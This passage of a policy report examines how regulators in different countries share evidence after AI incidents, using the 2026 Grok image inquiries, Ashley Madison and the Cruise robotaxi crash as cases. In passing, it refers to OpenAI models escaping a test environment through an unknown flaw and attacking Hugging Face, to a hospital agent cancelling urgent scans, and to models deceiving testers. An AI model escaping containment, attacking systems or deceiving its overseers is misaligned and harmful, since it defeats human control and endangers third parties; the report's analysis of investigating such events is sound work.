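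Any such agreement would have to cover many authorities, because regulators can claim jurisdiction over online services quite easily. PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, applies to foreign companies with a "real and substantial connection" to the country, and a physical presence is not required. In *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that the two American companies had this connection because they had users and revenue in Canada, applied their terms to Canadians and moved personal information across the border. A foreign company that sold a scheduling agent to Canadian hospitals would probably meet the test too.

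### The Grok inquiries of 2026

The two companies in that Canadian case were X Corp., which runs the social network X, and xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok. Both belong to the same corporate group. In late December 2025, xAI added a button that let users edit images on X, including other people's. Users soon produced sexualised images of real people, some of them children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million such images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children.

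The Canadian commissioner accepted that harmful images were present but took no position on how many there were. X reported removing 126 posts after complaints from users in Canada. xAI could not give a comparable figure for its own app because it had no reliable way of counting.

People could reach Grok in three ways, and these turned out to matter a great deal for regulators' powers:

- **Grok on X**, a chatbot built into the social network, which X Corp. provides.
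- **The @Grok account**, which xAI runs and which answers users in threads on X, by default in public when the thread is public.
- **Standalone Grok**, an app and website that xAI runs separately.

The new button crossed these boundaries by sending users from X to the standalone website, where they edited the picture and could then post it back on X. The original and edited pictures could therefore both appear on a regulated social network, even though the editing took place outside it.

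Seven authorities took up the matter. None became the lead for the rest, although several kept in touch with one another.

| Authority | Opened in 2026 | Respondent and legal question | Known position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | 12 January | X: illegal content and the protection of children | Open, narrowed to illegal content |
| California Attorney General | 14 January | xAI: state civil law and sexual images made without consent | No published outcome found |
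| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | 15 January | X and xAI: consent and appropriate use of personal information | Complaints well-founded and not resolved at the time of the findings |
| European Commission | 26 January | X: assessment and reduction of risks from Grok | Undecided |
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator | 3 February | X and xAI: lawful use of personal data and safeguards | No published decision found |
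| Data Protection Commission, Ireland | 17 February | X: compliance with the GDPR | No published decision found |
| Paris prosecutor | Judicial investigation on 6 May, after earlier inquiries | X, xAI, their parent company and two individuals: criminal offences | Last known to be with investigating judges |

California's attorney general demanded on 16 January, two days after announcing an investigation, that xAI immediately stop creating and distributing the images, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). He also demanded that xAI preserve all potentially relevant documents and confirm by 20 January that it had stopped, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Attorney General issued cease and desist demand to xAI*. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that the state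 was still investigating a month later.

In the EU, fixed rules produced two lead regulators. The Digital Services Act gives the European Commission main responsibility for policing systemic risks on the largest platforms. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an inquiry into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and had submitted a risk report beforehand. The Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, helped prepare the case and was to be associated with it under Article 66(3), according to IT-Online.

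The GDPR inquiry went to Ireland because X's European company is there. The Data Protection Commission (2026) opened it as lead authority for X across the EU and the wider European Economic Area. As the rule intends, this spared X a separate GDPR inquiry in each country. But the announcement covers Grok within the X platform and names only X's Irish company as a respondent, so xAI, which designed the model, may be outside the inquiry.

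### How Ofcom and the ICO divided the case

Ofcom acted early and quickly. It contacted X on 5 January, demanded an explanation by 9 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom (2026) said it would examine whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content before changing its service, taken steps to keep such content from users, removed it swiftly and kept children away from pornography. xAI had also answered Ofcom's questions by 9 January, and Ofcom was considering whether to investigate xAI as well.

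Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by standalone Grok. The Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography, so a chatbot that does none of these things is outside the Act. Images that a chatbot makes without searching the internet are generally outside it too, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with other users of the chatbot. Ofcom was still considering a narrower case about whether xAI used proper age checks for pornography.

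The ICO opened its inquiry the same day and could investigate matters that Ofcom could not, because data protection law applies to anyone who processes personal data, whether or not users share the result. The ICO therefore named both X and xAI and said it would examine Grok's development as well as its use, including the companies' legal grounds for processing people's data and the safeguards in Grok's design (ICO, 2026).

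Suppose someone uploads a colleague's photograph to standalone Grok, turns it into a sexual image and posts it on X. The ICO can ask whether xAI had a lawful basis for processing the photograph and why its safeguards failed. Ofcom can ask whether X foresaw the risk and how quickly it removed the post. If the user never posts the image, Ofcom can at most ask about age checks, but the ICO can still act. If the image shows a person who does not exist, the ICO has a much weaker case, because the company may not have misused any identifiable person's data. An invented image of a child could still be a crime, which would be a matter for the police.

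The subjects of the two investigations were not fully separate, because Ofcom's list also included X's duty to have regard to protecting users from breaches of privacy law, which is close to the ICO's remit. Both regulators said they were working closely together, and neither announcement named a lead. These are therefore coordinated investigations that will produce two decisions and could lead to two fines. *X marks the spot*, a commentary by the law firm Macfarlanes, describes them as announced simultaneously on 3 February, but Ofcom's was already three weeks old by then.

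The ICO is investigating xAI, so the image generator has not escaped scrutiny in the UK as a whole. Macfarlanes also writes that the gap in the Online Safety Act lets it do so, but this is true only of Ofcom's powers over illegal images. Ofcom has more specific rules on these images than the ICO, but because of the gap it could apply them only to the platform that spread the images. On 16 February the government proposed amending the law to apply duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots.

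A regulator that expects to share an AI case can learn from Ofcom, which checked its powers early. Ofcom had to distinguish the developer from the platform, and making an image from distributing it, before it could say what it would investigate. In the hospital case, the same check would cover the developer, the hospitals and the owner of the servers. Doing it in the first week would show which conduct falls outside the powers of every authority already involved, while there is still time to find another that can investigate it.

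### What the inquiries have decided

Canada finished first, less than five months after opening its investigation. On 11 June the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that X and xAI had no valid consent to use people's images in this way, and that a reasonable person would consider the practice inappropriate. Both companies had argued that users were responsible for what they asked Grok to make. The commissioner replied that the companies had built, hosted and offered the tool as a business. Because the findings applied equally to both companies, the commissioner's office covered them in one report and avoided the split between platform and developer that Ofcom faced.

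The investigation was fast, but it relied on the companies' written answers and on public sources, and the commissioner cannot order a company to change anything. JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026) reports a recommendation that X suspend Grok until it had comprehensive privacy safeguards. The companies disputed the findings but committed to some new measures. The commissioner was not satisfied that their safeguards worked, so the complaints stayed unresolved. In response to the case, the commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, called for the power to issue orders and fines, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada.

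Ofcom has stronger powers and has taken longer. It sent X legally binding requests for information and, in February, announced an audit in which its own researchers would test X and Grok, according to Digital Policy Alert. By October it had found that some accounts without age verification could still see pornography on X, and X changed its systems at once. Ofcom then concentrated on illegal content, without deciding whether X had broken its duties to protect children. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the age-check problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the case. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) describes this as a new phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties. Ofcom had not yet issued even a provisional decision, but promised another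 update before the end of the year.

The Commission's case was still open in early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system, and wants the Commission to say so clearly. The boundary between platform and chatbot therefore matters as much to the Commission as it did to Ofcom, although the Commission can treat it as part of the alleged breach, while Ofcom had to treat it as a limit on its powers.

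The French case is criminal and much broader. It began with complaints in January 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*. Prosecutors searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026 and summoned its owner, Elon Musk, for questioning, according to AP's *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation* (2026). On 6 May they passed the case to investigating judges. The suspected offences listed by the Paris prosecutor's office (2026) include unlawful collection of personal data, use of Grok to deny crimes against humanity, and complicity in possessing child sexual abuse images. The prosecutor asked the judges to place X, xAI and their parent company under formal investigation, along with Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive.

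The companies are based in the United States, and the Justice Department there had already refused in April to help France, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2026) summarised. The department's letter called the French requests an attempt to draw the United States into a "politically charged criminal proceeding". France could search an office in Paris without American help, but the hospital agent's developer has no office there. To lead that case, France would need either the company's cooperation or an American authority willing to collect the evidence.

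## Making it lawful to share evidence

Regulators can seldom just hand their files to one another, because the laws that let them demand documents usually also require them to keep those documents secret. In Canada, section 20 of the Government of Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000), known as PIPEDA, forbids the privacy commissioner from disclosing what the office learns in its work unless a listed exception applies. In the United States, the U.S. Code's *§ 57b–2* generally bars outsiders from examining documents that the FTC has compelled, unless whoever produced them consents. Article 28 of Regulation 1/2003, in the consolidated text from the European Union (2009), allows EU competition authorities to use information only for the purpose for which they acquired it.

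These rules protect companies that must answer regulators' demands for information. A developer that must give a regulator its source code needs some assurance that the code will not reach a competitor. The rules also stop authorities from getting round the limits on their own powers. A prosecutor who needs a judge's warrant to search an office for files should not be able to get them by asking a regulator instead.

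Regulators need a legal gateway to share confidential evidence, meaning a rule or agreement that permits one of them to pass it to another. Whoever organises a joint investigation has to know what evidence may be shared, what the recipient may do with it and who can block the transfer. They also have to know the recipient's law, because a recipient that cannot refuse a public records request cannot keep the evidence secret. Regulators can compare timetables, public documents and their readings of the law without a gateway.

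### Memoranda of understanding

A memorandum of understanding records how two authorities intend to cooperate, but it grants no power by itself. If a statute forbids one authority to disclose a document, signing a memorandum does not make the disclosure lawful. Either authority can also usually decline a request from the other.

Memoranda still matter because some statutes let authorities share evidence only after they have agreed terms in writing. Negotiating those terms takes time, so an organiser should find out in the first days of an inquiry which agreements already exist.

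### Statutory powers to share

Section 23.1 of PIPEDA lets the Canadian commissioner send information to a foreign authority that protects personal information or polices conduct substantially similar to a breach of PIPEDA. The information must be relevant to an actual or potential investigation of such conduct, or the commissioner must need to disclose it to get something useful in return. According to the Government of Canada's text of the section, the two authorities must first have a written arrangement that does three things:

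- limits the transfer to what is necessary;
- restricts the recipient to the original purpose;
- forbids the recipient to pass the information on without the commissioner's express consent.

The commissioner can refuse to share, but the company can't block sharing. Section 23 sets similar conditions for sharing with provincial privacy regulators but covers more information, because the commissioner may share anything that could help either office do its job.

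In the hospital case, the commissioner could send interview notes about the misdirected records to the French data protection authority under a written arrangement. Sending them to Canada's own medical regulator would be harder, because section 23 covers only privacy regulators. The commissioner could still give a government institution the company's official breach report if the report might help to investigate another breach of Canadian law, and could disclose whatever the privacy investigation itself required. Neither exception would support a regular exchange of evidence about the cancelled scans.

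The FTC has a comparable power under the SAFE WEB Act of 2006. It can share compelled documents, written answers and testimony with a foreign law enforcement agency that certifies in writing that it will keep them confidential and use them only for official law enforcement. The agency must have a legal basis for keeping them secret, and its case must concern one of the following:

- fraud, deception or practices substantially similar to those that the FTC's own laws prohibit;
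- a possible breach of a law that the FTC administers, if sharing would help the FTC's own case;
- with the US Attorney General's approval, crimes covered by a criminal legal assistance treaty.

The FTC can refuse to share evidence, and again the company has no veto. Its power to share does not cover antitrust evidence. The FTC can also share compelled material with American state enforcers under a simpler certification.

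An AI regulator could probably qualify as a recipient. The *U.S. SAFE WEB Act of 2006* defines a foreign law enforcement agency broadly enough to include investigative bodies of organisations made up of states, which should cover the European Commission's AI Office. The subject of the investigation is a bigger obstacle, because a U.S. Senate (2006) report on the bill described the power as one to share information about cross-border fraud, whereas the EU AI Act requires developers to manage systemic risks. The FTC has treated lax data security as an unfair practice, so it might be able to share evidence about how OpenAI secured its test environment. Evidence about why the models attacked Hugging Face would be harder to share unless it also helped an FTC case. PIPEDA is more restrictive about recipients, because section 23.1 refers to bodies that act under the legislation of "a foreign state",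 and the EU is not a state.

The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 116-173* (2020) extended the FTC's power only to 30 September 2027, and Congress does not appear to have extended it again. If the power lapses, foreign agencies will also have less reason to send evidence to the FTC, because the same Act protects their confidential material from American freedom of information requests. Agencies that open an inquiry in 2027 should complete their transfers before October or have a waiver ready.

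### Confidentiality waivers

A confidentiality waiver is a respondent's written consent for regulators to share its evidence with each other. The respondent decides which documents the waiver covers, who may receive them and how they may be used, and can block the whole exchange by not signing. Waivers are common in merger reviews. They can also cover evidence that a statutory gateway excludes, such as the FTC's antitrust files.

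A waiver covers only the signer's own secrets, so an AI developer cannot waive its users' privacy or the confidentiality of a cloud provider's documents. The law must also let the regulator sending the evidence disclose it on the basis of consent. American law allows this for the FTC, but section 20 of PIPEDA does not list a company's consent among its exceptions. The Canadian commissioner would therefore be wise to rely on section 23.1 even with a signed waiver.

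A waiver should name each authority, state the permitted purposes and cover conversations as well as files. If it refers only to documents, investigators may be unsure whether they can discuss an interview by telephone.

### Sharing without consent in competition law

Article 12 of Regulation 1/2003 goes much further than these powers. The European Commission and the EU's national competition authorities may share any matter of fact or law with each other, including confidential information, and use it in evidence. A company under investigation cannot veto the transfer. Its right to see the case file under Article 27 does not cover the authorities' correspondence with each other. Article 22 also allows one national authority to carry out an inspection for another.

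The recipient may use the information as evidence only to apply EU competition law, or national competition law in the same case, and only on the subject for which the sender collected it. A competition authority could not use Article 12 to give an AI developer's documents to a privacy regulator.

Article 12 also protects individuals. Suppose an authority that can fine only companies interviews an engineer and sends the transcript to a country that imprisons people for price-fixing. The second country may use the transcript to punish the engineer only if the interview protected the engineer's rights of defence as well as that country's own rules would have, and it still may not imprison the engineer. It may use the transcript more freely if the sending country's law provides for similar penalties against individuals. A similar rule would help an AI inquiry, because engineers would know the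 worst possible consequence of an interview before agreeing to it.

These rules may change. The Commission planned to propose a revision of the regulation in the third quarter of 2026, with agreement among member states no earlier than 2027, according to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025).

Outside the EU, regulators need a treaty to exchange evidence without consent. The EU's earlier competition agreements with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Korea exclude exchanging evidence, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2012). The agreement with Switzerland, in force since 1 December 2014, was the first to include it, according to McDermott's *Cooperation Agreement Between European Union and Switzerland in Competition Matters*. The Commission's announcement, *Competition*, lists the main conditions: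 both authorities must be investigating the same or related conduct, the recipient may use the evidence only to enforce its competition rules, and neither may use it to punish individuals.

The EU and Swiss competition authorities may exchange what a company disclosed in return for leniency only if the company consents in writing. They can, however, coordinate surprise inspections without a waiver from the company that confessed, as Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Competition Law Cooperation Agreement EU-Switzerland* (2012) points out. Neither authority can carry out an inspection for the other. The agreement entered into force two and a half years after the Commission proposed it, so regulators could not expect to negotiate a similar one after an AI incident in time to use it in the same inquiry.

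### The Ashley Madison investigation

The inquiry into the Ashley Madison data breach shows how different gateways can work together. Hackers began publishing the stolen data on 18 August 2015. Three days later, the Canadian and Australian privacy commissioners each told the company, Avid Life Media, that they were investigating.

Their joint report, *Joint investigation of Ashley Madison* (Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, 2016), credits a privacy enforcement arrangement among members of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a regional forum, and cites sections 11(2) and 23.1 of Canada's PIPEDA and section 40(2) of Australia's Privacy Act. Of the three sections, only 23.1 gives a power to share evidence abroad. The other two let the commissioners open investigations on their own initiative. The APEC arrangement apparently served as the written arrangement that section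 23.1 requires.

Canada's gateway was particularly important because the company had its headquarters and most of its staff in Toronto. Australia had jurisdiction because the company advertised there and collected Australians' data, but the company had no Australian office to inspect. The joint team interviewed four senior managers and studied written answers, operating procedures, training materials and information from the company's security consultant. Canadian technical analysts then checked this evidence against the data the hackers had published.

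The FTC used the SAFE WEB Act to share information with both partners, who in turn helped its investigation, according to the FTC (2016). Each authority could then act under its own law:

| Authority | Gateway | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Section 23.1 of PIPEDA, with the APEC arrangement | A compliance agreement that it could enforce in court |
| Australia | The APEC arrangement | An undertaking that it could enforce in court |
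| FTC | SAFE WEB Act | A settlement in the form of a court order, with a security programme and a payment of $828,500 |

Thirteen American states and the District of Columbia joined the FTC's settlement and received another $828,500.

According to the FTC, an international conference of privacy commissioners gave the three agencies an award, and its chair called their work a model for cross-border cooperation. It is a good model for investigating a company that cooperates. Avid Life Media made available the information and staff that investigators asked for, and all three authorities could treat poor data security as a breach of their own laws. After an AI incident, a developer might resist more, and a privacy regulator, a consumer regulator and the AI Office might find it harder to show that they were investigating similar conduct.

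### Sharing evidence from an AI system

Safety test results are the easiest AI evidence to share, because they resemble the confidential business records that the gateways already cover. The main difficulty is the purpose limit. Alabama, for example, demanded OpenAI's test records under consumer protection law, but an authority that wanted them to prevent a similar incident would have a different purpose. Authorities that expect to share evidence should therefore name the joint inquiry and all its lawful purposes in their first demand.

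Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, need much more caution. Anyone who copies them can run the model, and a purpose limit cannot recover a stolen copy. It is safer to leave the weights where they are and invite the partner's experts to watch a test on the developer's premises. This still requires a legal gateway, because what the experts see is confidential too.

User conversations contain personal data, sometimes about people who never used the system. In the hospital case, the logs would include patients' names and diagnoses. Even with the company's waiver, the French authority would have to follow the GDPR's rules on transfers outside the EU to send the logs to Canada. Investigators could avoid much of this problem by removing names and sending only the conversations that explain the fault.

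Arnold and Llerena noted that OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown security flaw. The software's maker needs to know about such a flaw at once because other people may be using the same software, but every extra copy of the details makes an attack more likely before a fix is ready. Investigators should report the flaw to the maker and the national cybersecurity agency through a separate channel, and keep the technical details out of the shared file until there is a fix.

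Companies can also report flaws themselves. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies that share qualifying information some protection from liability. Congress had extended the Act only to 30 September 2026, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*. A company that wants to rely on this protection would first need to check that the Act is still in force.

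The government that classified material decides who may see it, so a regulator's memorandum or a company's waiver cannot release it. Investigators will need security clearance. A joint team with uncleared members should ask early for an unclassified summary, because officials may take weeks to approve one.

### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

Article 78, the AI Act's main confidentiality rule, requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as investigations, national security interests and classified information. They may request only strictly necessary data, and they must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it for the reason they obtained it.

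The duty to delete could cause trouble in a joint investigation if the AI Office finished its case while a partner still needed the original logs for a court hearing. The partners should agree at the start who keeps the master copy and under which law.

Article 78(4) preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information, including across borders. Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the exchange is necessary, is consistent with international and trade agreements, and is covered by a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. The company does not have to consent, but either side can block the exchange by declining to make an arrangement or to send a particular document.

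Arnold and Llerena see Article 78(5) as a way for American officials to benefit from what the AI Office learns. In July they described the sharing system as something governments still had to set up. Article 78(5) also refers only to "regulatory authorities of third countries", which leaves unclear whether a state attorney general qualifies. To compare what OpenAI had told them about the Hugging Face intrusion, the AI Office and California would need to resolve that question or ask OpenAI for a waiver.

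### State laws that keep reports inside the state

Some American state laws restrict what states may pass on from developers' assessments of their internal use of AI. Arnold and Llerena criticise these laws and give Illinois as an example. Such an assessment might contain the first warning that a model deceives its testers, but the state agency that received it could be unable to alert a federal body with the expertise to respond.

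California's SB 53 allows more sharing of incident reports. The state may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The list does not include foreign regulators, so the AI Office should not count on receiving a report that a developer files in California.

An authority can often avoid these restrictions by requesting the evidence from the company instead of the agency. The secrecy duty binds the agency that holds the report, but the company is usually free to hand over its own copy. Alabama, for example, could demand from OpenAI everything that the company had given to California about the intrusion. This takes the company little extra work because it has already collected the documents, and the recipient holds them under its own law, free of another authority's limits on the purposes they can be used for. However, the recipient must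 have power over the company, and it does not learn what the first authority concluded from the evidence.

### Why a company would sign or refuse a waiver

A company under investigation may sign a waiver to avoid answering the same questions several times. If it believes the facts support its case, it also benefits when every authority sees the same evidence. By offering a waiver early, it can set the terms before a statutory power or a new demand makes its consent less valuable.

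A company's strongest reason to refuse a waiver is that evidence given to one authority could support a fine from another. OpenAI's lawyers, for example, would have good reason to reject any waiver that let the states use documents about the intrusion in their cases over ChatGPT. They might also fear that an authority receiving the documents would have to publish them under its public records law, or that sharing them would weaken the company's right to keep legal advice private.

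Authorities can address some of these concerns by limiting the waiver to one incident, excluding legal advice and model weights, and promising to notify the company before any further disclosure. They could also adopt the protection that competition law gives individuals. They should not promise to overlook a breach that the documents reveal, because that would go beyond keeping the documents confidential.

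As the victim, Hugging Face might sign a waiver more readily than OpenAI. Authorities could then share Hugging Face's logs of the attack even if OpenAI refused to sign a waiver for its own documents. The authorities would still have to protect any customer data in the logs.

| Situation | Route to try first | What could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy regulators in different countries | Statutory power with a written arrangement | No arrangement, or laws that are too different |
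| The FTC and a foreign authority | SAFE WEB Act with written certification | Antitrust evidence, dissimilar conduct, or expiry on 30 September 2027 |
| Competition authorities within the EU | Article 12 of Regulation 1/2003 | Use outside competition law |
| The AI Office and a regulator outside the EU | Article 78(5) of the AI Act | No confidentiality arrangement |
| Different types of regulator in one country | A specific statutory exception, then a waiver | The sender's secrecy law, or the company's refusal |
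| No gateway and no waiver | A direct demand to the company for the same documents | No power over the company |
| Model weights | A supervised test where the weights are stored | No gateway for what the visitors see |
| Classified material | An unclassified summary | The government that classified it |

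## Collecting and testing the evidence together

Regulators that may lawfully share evidence still have to get it from a respondent that knows far more about the event than they do. They can send one demand to preserve evidence, agree on one list of questions, interview witnesses together, keep a shared evidence log and test the technology jointly. A robotaxi crash in San Francisco shows what can go wrong when regulators work separately.

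### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. It answered to the federal vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and to two California agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates passenger services. The two state agencies' jurisdictions overlapped, according to San Francisco's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

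On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

By the next morning Cruise had a 45-second, nine-camera recording of the dragging, and more than 100 employees had learned of it before the company began briefing officials. This account comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. Cruise's staff planned to play the recording at each meeting and let the "video speak for itself". They prepared answers about the dragging for the NHTSA meeting but did not intend to raise it themselves.

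| Authority | What Cruise showed or told it on 3 October | When it first had or clearly saw the full recording |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A video that kept freezing and that Cruise paused after the impact; nothing about the dragging | 1:40 pm on 3 October |
| DMV, with the California Highway Patrol | Disputed: most Cruise staff said they had played the full recording over a poor connection, but the DMV said the footage ended when the car first stopped; nothing about the dragging | 13 October |
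| CPUC | A telephone call that left out the dragging; Cruise's employee recalled offering to show the video, but the CPUC's analyst did not | 19 October |
| San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department | The full recording, played several times without technical problems | 3:30 pm meeting on 3 October |

After watching the recording, a city official asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath it, and Cruise said yes. That afternoon, a federal regulator and three city agencies had this crucial fact or the means to find it, but the DMV, which decided whether Cruise's cars could stay on the road, had neither.

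The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency, which a DMV spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) was NHTSA. On 10 October the DMV asked Cruise for footage from all nine cameras. Three days later Cruise showed it a longer video from six cameras, without the lower front views that captured the impact and dragging most clearly. The officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the original recording the same day.

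Cruise also left the dragging out of two written reports to NHTSA, although the agency's rules require companies to describe what happened after a crash as well as during it. A paralegal prepared both reports and filed the second without a lawyer's review. Cruise described the dragging in a third report on 3 November, after GM urged it to.

The company then faced several penalties:

- On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, as the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) announced. The order cited both the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose it.
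- NHTSA opened a safety investigation, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. In September 2024 the agency fined the company $1.5 million for incomplete reports, according to the news article *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*.
- The CPUC began sanctions proceedings in December 2023, and Cruise paid $112,500 in 2024 to resolve them.
- In November 2024 Cruise accepted a criminal fine of $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, as Claims Journal (2024) reported.

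Cruise was criminally charged with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Ten months earlier, the law firm Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It had reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but none of the regulators. Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but did not cover GM's. The report is a good source for who said what and when, but regulators should reach their own conclusions about intent.

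If the authorities had kept a shared file, the DMV could have seen the full recording on the afternoon after the crash. Instead, it had to rely on a conversation between agencies and then wait until 13 October for its copy. A joint inquiry would still not have made Cruise more candid.

### One preservation demand and one list of questions

Regulators should send the preservation demand first, because many computer systems delete old logs automatically. A joint letter is the quickest form, and the letter 15 state attorneys general sent to OpenAI in August 2026 is a useful model. The letter should describe the event, cover records from a period that starts well before it, and tell the company to suspend automatic deletion. Regulators should also send the demand to cloud providers and victims, who may hold records the company does not control.

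A preservation letter may not bind the company in every country, so regulators that can issue formal preservation orders should follow up with orders covering the same material. If privacy law would normally require the company to delete some of that material, the privacy regulator can explain how to store it with restricted access instead.

Regulators then have three main ways to send their questions:

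- **One request with several legal bases.** The company answers once, and everyone works from the same text. But if it challenges one of the legal bases in court, the answers may be late for every regulator.
- **Identical requests from each regulator.** Each regulator receives the answers under its own law and can enforce its request alone. The company has more paperwork, and the regulators have to keep any later changes consistent.
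- **One request from one regulator, which passes on the answers.** This takes the least work but depends on that regulator's powers and on a legal gateway to each partner.

In an AI incident, it is usually safest for each regulator to send the company the same request, because the regulators are likely to have different powers and may lack legal gateways for sharing information. They can reduce the burden on the company by agreeing on definitions, file formats and a deadline, and by letting it upload one set of documents for all of them. Each regulator can add a short annex of questions that only it has the power to ask. In the case of the hospital agent that cancelled urgent scans, the medical regulator might use its annex to ask how doctors checked the agent's decisions.

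The wording of the questions also matters. Some Cruise employees thought NHTSA could have asked about the dragging if it wanted to know more. A joint list of questions should therefore start by asking for everything the system did, from before the first sign of trouble until someone shut it down. It should also require the company to correct any answer that turns out to be incomplete.

Regulators should also ask what the company has told other authorities. After suspending Cruise, the DMV required it to hand over everything it had given NHTSA for that agency's investigation. A joint inquiry should include this request in its first set of questions.

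### Joint interviews and a shared evidence log

Regulators can all attend an interview, or one can ask the questions while the others listen and suggest more. A single interviewer is usually better for junior staff, who may find a room full of officials intimidating. Before the interview, the regulators need to agree on whether the witness must answer and how each may use the answers. If only one regulator could prosecute the witness, that regulator may have to stay away or hold a separate interview with stronger protections.

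Investigators should also interview witnesses early. Cruise cut a large part of its workforce in December 2023, and Quinn Emanuel could not interview four of the contractors who had been at the crash scene. Some had lost their jobs and refused, and others did not reply.

Regulators should record every briefing and get a copy of whatever the company shows them. Cruise's security staff examined the presenter's computer but could not establish which video he had shown to the DMV. A recording of the meeting would probably have settled the dispute over what he showed.

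An evidence log lists each item with its source, the time it arrived, the legal power used to obtain it, any limits on its use and everyone who has had access. For digital files, the log should include a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. Cruise had versions of its video that lasted 4, 12, 14, 21 and 45 seconds. With hashes in a shared log, two agencies could tell at once whether they had the same version.

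Regulators that cannot share the evidence itself may still be able to share parts of the log. If the log shows that one regulator has a recording from nine cameras, another will know what to request from the company. The organiser should check that the entries do not reveal confidential information.

### How aviation investigators admit outsiders

In aviation, Annex 13 gives accredited representatives much more than a copy of the final report. Under the direction of the investigator in charge, they may:

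- visit the scene and examine the wreckage;
- obtain witness information and suggest questions;
- see all relevant evidence as soon as possible and receive copies of documents;
- take part when specialists read the flight recorders or test components;
- attend progress meetings, including discussions of causes and recommendations;
- make submissions about any part of the investigation.

In return, they must supply the relevant information they have and may not disclose the progress or findings of the investigation without permission. They can bring advisers, and the representative of the state of manufacture often brings engineers from the company that built the aircraft.

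If AI regulators adopted the same rights for the hospital agent, a French official could watch a test of the agent in California and propose changes to it while the engineers were running it. At present, the official might receive only a written summary several weeks later. By then, it could be too late to repeat the test with a different instruction or an earlier version of the software.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also admits companies directly to its investigations through its party system. The NTSB can appoint an organisation as a party if the organisation's employees, activities or products were involved in the accident and it can supply suitable technical experts. In an airline crash, the parties might include the airline, the pilots' union and the makers of the aircraft and engines. The federal aviation regulator takes part by right. Lawyers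 and people who represent insurers or claimants cannot act for a party.

The experts join working groups, each led by an NTSB investigator, and help establish the facts. The company's engineers may be the only people who can explain what a reading means or quickly find the right drawing. The experts do not write the NTSB's analysis or decide the probable cause, though a party can submit its own proposed findings.

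Critics object that this lets a company shape an inquiry into its own product. Its engineers hear about problems early, may steer the group towards an explanation that suits the company, and can help it prepare for lawsuits. The research organisation RAND raised this conflict of interest in a review the NTSB commissioned in the late 1990s, and recommended that the board use independent experts more.

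The NTSB argues in its defence that it controls the investigation and that the parties check one another. For example, an aircraft maker that tries to blame the pilots has to do so in front of their union. The board can also punish a party that breaks its rules. In 2018 it removed Tesla from an inquiry into a fatal crash after the company published information about it, although Tesla said it had withdrawn. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information about a door panel that blew out of a 737 MAX 9, because the company had discussed the investigation with journalists. The NTSB said it would subpoena any further records it needed from Boeing.

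This defence is weaker for AI because the developer may have no opponent that understands the model as well as it does. In the OpenAI case, Hugging Face could partly check OpenAI's account against its own logs. In the hospital case, the hospitals could describe what the agent did but probably not explain why. An AI inquiry would need independent specialists who could challenge the developer's explanation.

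In an enforcement investigation, a developer that sees the regulators' evidence early can adjust its defence. The regulators should still use the developer's engineers to explain the system and help run tests under supervision. But they should not let the company choose which evidence is relevant, sit in on interviews with its employees or join discussions of the findings. Cruise's briefings show the risk of relying on a company under investigation to select the evidence.

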